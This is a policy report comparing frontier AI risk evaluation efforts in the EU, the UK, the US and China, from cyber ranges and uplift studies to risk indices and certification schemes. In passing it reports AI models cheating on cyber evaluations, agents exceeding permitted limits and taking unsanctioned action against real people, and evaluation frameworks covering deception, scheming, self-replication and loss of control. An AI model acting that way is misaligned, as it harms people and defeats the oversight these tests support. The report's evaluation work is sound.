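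|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark X | 61% | 64% | Yes |
| Benchmark Y | 58% | 52% | No |

A would meet the benchmark condition if only X counted. If Y also counted, A would have to show that the 6-point gain did not materially increase the risk. The Code does not list the relevant benchmarks, so A has an incentive to argue that Y is irrelevant. A common suite would make that argument harder by fixing the tests before anyone knew the scores.

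Even the result on X is uncertain. If X has 200 questions and A treats the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 points below B's model to 6 points above it. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information about the reference model.

If the two developers have used different tests, A could run X on B's public model. Refusals might lower B's score, but that error would be a safe one because it would make the exemption harder to get. A could also ask B for benchmark Y, though B may refuse because the questions are hazardous or commercially valuable. If A cannot make a sound comparison, it does not qualify and must bring in outside evaluators, unless it cannot find any. In that case, the lack of common tests adds to A's work and expenses but does not in itself make the public less safe.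 The greater danger is that A makes a poor comparison and the AI Office accepts it.

Common tests alone would not let a signatory use most competitors' models as references. Samwald and colleagues assume that a signatory has sufficient visibility into its own models, but into other models only if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. A competitor's closed model will rarely meet that standard. An open-weight model comes closer, but its developer may not have disclosed the other information needed.

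The exemption is therefore most useful within a single company, where one team can run the same tests on both models. The team may still have to retest the older model when it replaces a benchmark. If a reference model loses its safe status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### Standard benchmarks and how quickly they date

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, makes a stronger case for standardisation than the Code does. He wrote this external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The study mainly concerns the earlier decision of which models should count as posing systemic risk.

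Vanschoren warns that without standard procedures and protection against gaming, providers could manipulate benchmark results, and nobody could compare results across models. He recommends that regulators take an active part in defining the benchmarks and overseeing their development. Shared testing infrastructure would reduce the cost to each developer.

He also proposes two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would undergo a fairly inexpensive set of general capability benchmarks, along with efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and models intended for high-risk uses whatever their general capability, would also undergo more rigorous tests for risks such as cyber offence and CBRN weapons.

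This would save money, but it conflicts somewhat with Vanschoren's argument that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable overall. For example, a small model trained heavily on virology papers might score poorly on general benchmarks and show no sign of manipulation or loss of control. It would reach the biological tests only if someone recognised its intended use as high-risk. Including a few cheap biology and cyber questions in the first tier would reduce the chance of missing such a model.

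A more general objection to common tests is that a fixed suite written into law would soon go out of date. If the Code had named Cybench in July 2025, signatories would now have to run a saturated benchmark. Signatories might also prepare their models for the required tests and neglect new risks. Vanschoren agrees that static safety benchmarks will become obsolete as models advance.

The Code avoids this problem by referring to the state of the art, so the requirement can become stricter without any change to the text. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. Signatories may have to update a Model Report when better evaluation methods make the old assessment unreliable. They can also use alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

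The drawback is that two signatories can both reasonably claim to use state-of-the-art tests and still produce results that nobody can compare. The AI Office can ask them to justify their choices, but only after they have made them. Vanschoren suggests a compromise in which expert groups develop and validate new benchmarks, with updates about every six months. The law could require providers to use the current suite without specifying its contents. This seems better than a permanent list or complete freedom of choice, provided the experts can keep up and developers have time to run each new version.

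### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

On 3 August it published a report on a July meeting with the Code's signatories. One topic was marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer release a riskier model because competitors already offer similarly unsafe ones. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office considers these clauses acceptable only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, but has not settled on a method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe. A developer relying on such a clause would have the same difficulty as Developer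 A in comparing its model with a competitor's.

The first formal requests for information followed later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets of requests, one on safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other on copyright and training data.

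Accounts also differ on how many companies had to answer the safety questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, while Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese firms. A request for information does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the rules.

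The AI Office could get comparable results by testing the models itself. Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced by Better Regulation, allows it to evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. If the evaluators gave several models the same tasks under the same conditions, the EU would in practice have a common test like those some national institutes already run.

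The Commission has begun to prepare for this. In September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their permitted limits, a spokesman said the Commission could evaluate models and order their recall (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. None of these accounts describes which tests the Commission would run or whether every provider would face the same ones.

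The European Commission's other recent work concerns process. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, gives a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility for risk within a company. In November the AI Office invited proposals on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period.

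The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop for January 2027 that will cover evaluators' qualifications, access and right to publish. Embedded evaluators could discover weak elicitation or selective reporting that an outsider would miss. But if each examines a different company's tests, their findings will still be hard to compare unless they also agree on some tests to run at every company.

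## How government institutes test several developers' models

The surest way to get comparable results is for one organisation to give every company's model the same test. A government institute is well suited to this because it has no model of its own to promote, and developers may show it versions they would not show a competitor. The UK's institute, AISI, has come closest. It has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and by the summer of 2026 it had tested models from several American and Chinese developers on the same simulated attack.

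### The Last Ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a suite of 96 tasks, each on a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering, at four levels of difficulty. The other combines such skills in a cyber range. The range AISI has used most widely, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections.

The model starts with access to the network, like an intruder who has already got in. It has to find out what is on the network, exploit one weakness after another and take control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps. Each full attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

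In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch had earlier reported 2 for GPT-5.5. By AISI's figures, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint tied with GPT-5.5, which fits Epoch AI's explanation of why commentators disagreed about the two models.

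AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished it in 1 of 10 attempts. By then, four closed models had finished the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

| Model | Successes in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 | 95% interval for the success rate |
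|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 | 0% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | – | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 | 22 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | – | 26% to 88% |
| Best closed model by July 2026 | 7 | – | 35% to 93% |

The average number of steps completed measures partial progress. Opus 4.6 never finished, but it typically got halfway, and a model that stalled at step 3 would be much less dangerous. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps in the July comparison.

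A single institute does not always test every model under the same conditions. In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten attempts with the full budget, while Claude Opus 4.5 had five. GPT-4o had ten attempts but stopped at 10 million tokens. In the July comparison, the American closed models had their system-level safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

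### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish the range, because one genuine success proves it. Staff still have to check how the model succeeded. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Ten attempts are also enough to distinguish models with very different capabilities. If Kimi K3 and the best closed model were equally capable, chance would divide their eight successes at least as unevenly as 7 to 1 only about 2% of the time. But ten attempts are too few for closer comparisons. The newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded six times and the first succeeded three times, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time. A real improvement is more likely given that the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first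 had never done.

Ten failures are harder to interpret than one success, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. An attacker who made 30 independent attempts with that model would have a 96% chance of at least one success, although on a real network the early failures might alert the defenders.

More attempts would reduce the uncertainty, and they need not be expensive. AISI put the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. If 30 of them succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate would shrink to between 21% and 40%.

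But even 100 attempts would only measure performance on one network. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks because it has so few ranges. It also cannot tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. For example, Cooling Tower concerns the technology that controls industrial equipment, but the first Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

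The Last Ones is also an easy target. AISI planted the weaknesses, left out active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. Success shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has gained access.

Zero Energy, the harder range, addresses some of these weaknesses. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and gave it automated protection against attacks on individual machines. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it still had no security team responding to alerts and none of the cloud services that most organisations use. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run, so speed and cost are the main measures left for comparing them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

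The published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI models, so it is not yet a common test across developers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test models from other companies.

### Inspect as shared infrastructure

An institute can also make testing more uniform by sharing its software. AISI released Inspect, its framework for evaluating language models, as open-source code in April 2024. Inspect handles prompts, tool use, multi-turn conversations and grading by another model, so developers don't each have to build these parts of a harness themselves.

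AISI has since added to it. Inspect Evals, announced in November 2024, supplies dozens of ready-made evaluations. A toolkit from August 2025 helps evaluators run agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to stop an agent from affecting anything outside. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which makes public more of the software behind its own tests.

Suppose two developers run the same 40 hacking challenges, each with its own testing code. One developer's code might cut off a slow command after a minute and the other's after an hour, so the same model could get two different scores. If both developers use the same Inspect code and settings, that difference disappears.

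Evaluators that use Inspect can still choose different tasks and settings. AISI uses different token budgets for different purposes. When it tracks progress over time, it limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens, because recent models would succeed too often with more for the trend to be measurable. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. A developer seeking its model's upper limit would be right to use a larger budget, but could not then compare its score with AISI's.

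### The international network

Several governments have tried to agree on testing methods through a network of their institutes, which they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects a sharper focus on the science of measurement, and that the UK is the network's coordinator. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

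The members have also tested models together. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes an exercise on AI agents led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, with Australia, Canada, the EU and others taking part. The exercise covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, and aimed to develop better shared ways of testing agents. It helps prepare for common testing because institutes can discover where their procedures differ before anyone relies on the scores.

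The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) completed its first best practice document in July 2026, for independent evaluators who use existing tests with automatic marking. To make results comparable, the network says evaluators should always mark answers with the same criteria and the same marker, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

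For example, Model A might score 60% with one prompt and 50% with another, while Model B scores 45% and 65%. A is ahead if evaluators use the first prompt for both, but B is ahead by 65% to 60% if they compare each model's best score. Dangerous capability evaluations usually need to measure the most each model can do, so a common suite would have to give every model a similar opportunity to perform at its best, which might mean using different prompts for different models.

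The document also advises evaluators to check automatic marking against human judgement and to record each change to the procedure. It recommends looking for saturated tests when assessing frontier models and keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination.

It does not specify which tests to run. It also excludes agentic evaluations, red-teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agentic evaluations too. These exclusions cover much of what developers need for decisions about dangerous capabilities. The Last Ones, for instance, is outside its scope. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will give particular attention to agents.

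### The American route

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards for American industry. CAISI tests models and has also worked on common methods. Its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, was one of the main sources for the network's document, which took from it the design principles of comparability, realism and cost control. The guidance helps evaluators choose benchmarks and run them well, but it does not provide a common suite.

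In its own evaluations, CAISI can compare models that have not all attempted the same tasks. Its method draws on item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

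This could be useful for a common suite, because developers would not have to repeat every old test whenever someone added a new one. However, the results can be linked only if the models share enough tasks, and a model tested on few tasks gets an imprecise score. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run, so its score rested on one benchmark, ExploitBench, and had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

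ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

CAISI has also compared models in other fields. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, covered cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. CAISI found that it trailed leading American models and improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1. These comparisons show that CAISI can run the same tests on rival developers' models, but they do not commit the developers to take those tests before each release. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it does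 not legally require this either.

### Standard uplift studies

A range is easy to repeat because it needs no volunteers. Uplift studies are slower, and their results are even harder to compare across developers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes a standard method for these studies, with institutes as coordinators.

Their review lists nine published studies of harmful tasks. Four do not give a sample size, and only one released its data. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that people with the model scored 2.1 times as high as those without it when they drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. But a later Anthropic card gave the same model a ratio of 1.5 on a task that the review describes in the same words.

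Vaccaro and colleagues want each study to have at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only condition shows whether people contribute anything or are just passing on its answers. The main measure would be the uplift ratio:

*U* = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

In the first section's example, 70% of volunteers succeeded with the model and 45% without it, so *U* is about 1.56. If nobody succeeds without the model and some succeed with it, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model gives people a new capability.

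They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and suggest *U* ≥ 5 as an example. Such studies can be fairly small. If 10% of people succeed unaided, detecting a rise to 50% would take only about 30 people per group, while detecting the rise from 45% to 70% would take nearly 100.

The ratio is less comparable across tasks than it looks. When 45% of people succeed unaided, *U* cannot exceed 2.2 even if everyone succeeds with the model, so it could never reach a threshold of 5. A rise from 1% to 5% meets that threshold but may matter less than a rise from 20% to 80%, which does not meet it. The ratio could also be infinite just because nobody in the control group happened to succeed. In a control group of eight, the size used in one study on the list, there is about a 43% chance of this even if the true success rate is 10%.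 A common format should therefore give both success rates and their uncertainty alongside the ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

Under this proposal, the institutes would review each study's design before it began and store the plan in a secure registry, so that a developer could not quietly change the measure after seeing the results. They would also help developers run the studies, keep the results from different companies together and look for trends across the industry. Regulators would decide what ratio should trigger a review.

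Volunteers would attempt harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and developers would not all have to use the same substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as the expertise and materials they require, then testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. The approach is sensible, but someone would have to show that it works for dangerous tasks, where direct evidence is hardest to get.

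To avoid repeating a long study for every release, they also suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. The review contains only nine uplift ratios, spread across several tasks, so a formula using a few benchmarks could fit them well by chance. Institutes could gradually build a larger dataset by collecting results from studies with the same design.

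### Access, mandate, capacity and independence

An institute can only compare the models it can test. AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025 as voluntary, and has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers' cooperation matters most for unreleased models and for versions without safeguards. It also affects which checkpoint the institute tests, which can change the results. For example, the newer Mythos checkpoint had twice as many successes as the first.

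Voluntary access could bias the results, because a developer may be least willing to cooperate when it expects an embarrassing score. AISI can test open-weight models without permission once they are public, but by then nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis for testing, since the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model without relying on a partnership.

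Capacity is a more immediate problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did. To supply a common suite that also covered biology and chemistry, an institute would need other specialists and secure facilities. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and go further only where they find a signal that could change a decision.

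Institutes can also pause testing. During a cyber evaluation that AISI disclosed in August 2026, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, and could resume most of its work. If every developer had needed a result from AISI before releasing a model, they would have had to wait for testing to resume or release without one. A second institute able to run the same suite would reduce this risk.

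Government institutes are more independent than developers' own staff, but they still need the companies' cooperation. So far this has not stopped AISI from publishing unwelcome findings. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Institutes also need to be independent of national interests for foreign developers to trust their comparisons. CAISI (2026) says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. A Chinese developer might reasonably want another institute to check CAISI's measurements, although this advocacy does not make them wrong. AISI's part in the Kimi K3 evaluation was a step in that direction, but a limited one because the UK and the US are close allies. Using ExploitBench also helped, because it is public and Moonshot AI can run it itself.

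## Chinese initiatives for common frontier risk evaluation

China does not belong to the international network of institutes, so Chinese comparisons of frontier models have developed separately. Concordia AI, an independent AI safety social enterprise, runs public benchmarks on models from 15 developers around the world. The Shanghai AI Laboratory measures models against its own warning lines. Government-linked bodies have written national frameworks and certify models that companies submit for testing, though much of their work concerns content and product security rather than mass harm.

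### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control for developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In its announcement, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It argues that developers' self-assessments are not standardised or independently checked, and that one-off tests by outsiders do not track changes over time.

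Each model gets a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how it behaves, for example whether it refuses harmful requests. These are the main results from the first report:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful in cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software vulnerabilities | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
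| Cybench | Capture-the-flag challenges | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting biological protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench CloningScenarios | Cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Scores rose slightly |
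| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology prompts | 40% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology prompts | 15% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry prompts | 30% of models refused over 80%; 25% refused under 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
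| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

Concordia used two biology refusal tests, and the share of models that pass depends heavily on which one is used. Under an 80% refusal standard, 40% of models would have passed on SciKnowEval alone, compared with 15% on SOSBench-Bio alone.

The platform's top Cybench score was 40, but Anthropic later reported 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models probably explain much of the gap, but a developer can also put more effort into eliciting its own model's capabilities than a monitor can put into each of dozens of models. A monitor's scores may therefore rank models fairly but understate what all of them can do.

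MASK is only indirect evidence about loss of control. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its capabilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but a model's level of honesty does not show whether it is capable of evading oversight.

### From two scores to one index

Concordia also gives each model a Risk Index in each domain. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices, even though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the best models at biology, so good safeguards evidently lower the index.

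The highest index reached by any model rose over the year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. These are cumulative maximums, which can never fall and which a single unusually risky model can raise, so they do not show that the typical model became riskier. The indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early in the first three domains and then declined, while Grok's rose sharply in loss of control and Hunyuan's in biological risks.

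The announcement does not give the formula for the index. This is a real gap, because two sensible formulas can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose Model A has a Capability Score of 90 and a Safety Score of 80, and Model B has 40 and 50. One possible index multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety, and another subtracts safety from capability. (Both are invented for this example.)

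| | Model A | Model B | Which is riskier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100 | 90 × 0.2 = 18 | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | B |
| Capability − safety | 90 − 80 = 10 | 40 − 50 = −10 | A |

The first formula could suit someone worried about how often a model gives useful help with harmful requests. The second puts more weight on raw capability. Neither is obviously wrong, so a buyer or regulator needs to know which kind of formula an index uses.

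Another Concordia measure, the Risk Pareto Frontier, avoids this problem. A model is on the frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. If only A and B were compared, both would be on it whatever the formula, so the frontier doesn't show which is worse. Most of the models on Concordia's frontier were reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

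Concordia AI has continued to maintain the platform. In its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, it announced a report for the first quarter of 2026 with a headline that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. It released version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In an August newsletter headline, it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version makes such a large rise hard to interpret, because a change in the tests or the scale can move an index as much as a change in the models. Rescoring some older models on version 2.0 would separate the two effects.

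### Who gets ranked, and with whose help

Concordia describes its evaluations as independent, and it names the model families that do well and badly. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, similarly has a dashboard, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, that ranks frontier models by their average score on a set of benchmarks, including a Risk Index based on six tests for high-risk behaviour. By contrast, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots the best score so far in each domain, so readers can use it to follow the frontier but not to choose between two products.

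A third approach is to compare what developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists eight developers' own tests side by side, with columns for DeepSeek's R1, Z.AI's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. This shows who tests for what, but the scores in different columns come from different tests.

An outside monitor does not need anyone's permission to test a model, so a developer can't avoid a bad result by declining to take part. However, the monitor usually tests the finished product with its safeguards on, so refusals can hide what a closed model could do. An index that gives credit for safeguards is also a poor guide to whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

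This matters most for open-weight models, since users can fine-tune the safeguards away. Concordia found that open-weight models were generally as capable and as safe as proprietary ones, but the safety finding holds only for models that users haven't modified. In November 2026 Concordia and the developer Z.AI addressed the risks of open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors are five Concordia staff and three Z.AI staff. Z.AI's involvement makes it more likely that at least one developer will use the framework, but it also means that Concordia will have to keep its work with Z.AI separate from any rating of Z.AI's models.

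### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's coloured zones

In 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broader Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, covering everything from identifying risks to governance. The laboratory then applied it to recent models in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
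- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Western developers usually concentrate on a shorter list, although the Frontier Model Forum notes that some also test for deception.

For each risk, the Shanghai laboratory considers the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that would enable the harm. For example, a model that can write malicious code is a greater risk if a criminal group can use it with internet access than if a few vetted researchers use it on an isolated machine.

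The laboratory sorts models into zones using two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone.

In July 2025 every recent frontier model it assessed was in a green or yellow zone, below the red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and for deception and scheming, but certain reasoning models were yellow.

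These findings are now dated, especially on cybersecurity. OpenAI has since determined that its GPT-6.2 models meet its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and models have begun to complete AISI's cyber ranges. This does not mean that the laboratory was wrong in 2025. It also does not show that OpenAI's Critical level corresponds to a Shanghai red line, and nobody has published a conversion between the two.

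Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Lab's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* came out in February 2026. It adds more complex cyber scenarios and tests whether newly released language models can persuade other language models. It also studies "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it expands its own memory and tools without supervision. The report proposes and tests ways to reduce these risks.

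The new version is a partial update that assesses five areas and omits biological and chemical risks and collusion. Its cyber scenarios are also harder, which makes it difficult to compare cyber results from 2026 with those from 2025. On AI45Lab, its website for this work, the laboratory recommends periodic re-evaluation and versioned assessments. It would need to keep some scenarios the same across versions to show a trend.

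Applying the same thresholds to every model goes further than most Western proposals so far, which let each developer set its own. But thresholds set by a research laboratory do not oblige a developer to act when its model crosses them. The laboratory also builds its own models, the Intern series, so it is not an entirely neutral evaluator.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another research benchmark from Beijing, appeared the same month. It presents a framework for evaluating frontier risks, and most of the team works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. With several Chinese benchmarks available, a Chinese developer can still choose the one that suits it, as an American developer can.

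### National frameworks and industry commitments

China's official framework is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee TC260 first issued in September 2024. According to the summary in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), it sets out principles and safety guidelines, mainly for the private sector, and encourages cooperation among the parties involved. This gives companies a common vocabulary for risk, but not a common test. TC260 had reached version 3.0 by September 2026. Earlier that month, Concordia's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had identified loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

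The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's closest counterpart to AISI or CAISI. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI, but expect it to face substantial domestic challenges and growing geopolitical tension. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, which reflects its structure better than the English name does. Its members include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry.

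CnAISDA has convened discussions on evaluation but, unlike AISI, has not published common test results. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door session on evaluation, standards and cooperation for frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

A year earlier, at a CnAISDA meeting in Shanghai, CAICT had led the release of the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for Chinese companies. The framework builds on commitments that the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) published in December 2024, adding international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. CAICT says it will work with the signatories to implement the framework through disclosure and test verification.

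Test verification could be the start of a common suite. CAICT is well placed to build one because it is a member of CnAISDA, provides the AIIA's secretariat and already runs assessments. In the United States, the Frontier Model Forum and CAISI split similar roles. However, CAICT may have to judge companies in the alliance it helps run, a conflict of interest much like the one that worried Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

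### Certificates and content rules

CAICT's assessments resemble product certification. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Chinese companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publishes the results. One of the benchmark's five categories includes the safety and security of coding models. The same examiner tests every entrant, which is an advantage over self-assessment. But a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register, so the published results may make the industry look safer than it is.

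In another industry ministry project, a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, arguing that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standardised testing platform. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* links the project to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Companies can contribute expertise that the ministry lacks, but those that help write the test will know more about it than their competitors.

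The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official documents use it for everything from leaked personal data to loss of control. A Chinese "AI safety" test may therefore have little to do with dangerous capabilities. For example, CAICT's Fangsheng platform checks answers for gender bias, violent content and threats to "public order and morality". The national standard for generative AI services has rules on personal information and copyrighted works in training data. CSET's translation of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, includes a warning that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce.

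Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research finding that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. The standards treat departures from narratives approved by the Communist Party as a risk to content security.

Like AILuminate, content tests mainly measure what a model is willing to say. A model with expert knowledge of virology could pass them, while a model that knows almost no virology could fail them by discussing Chinese politics freely.

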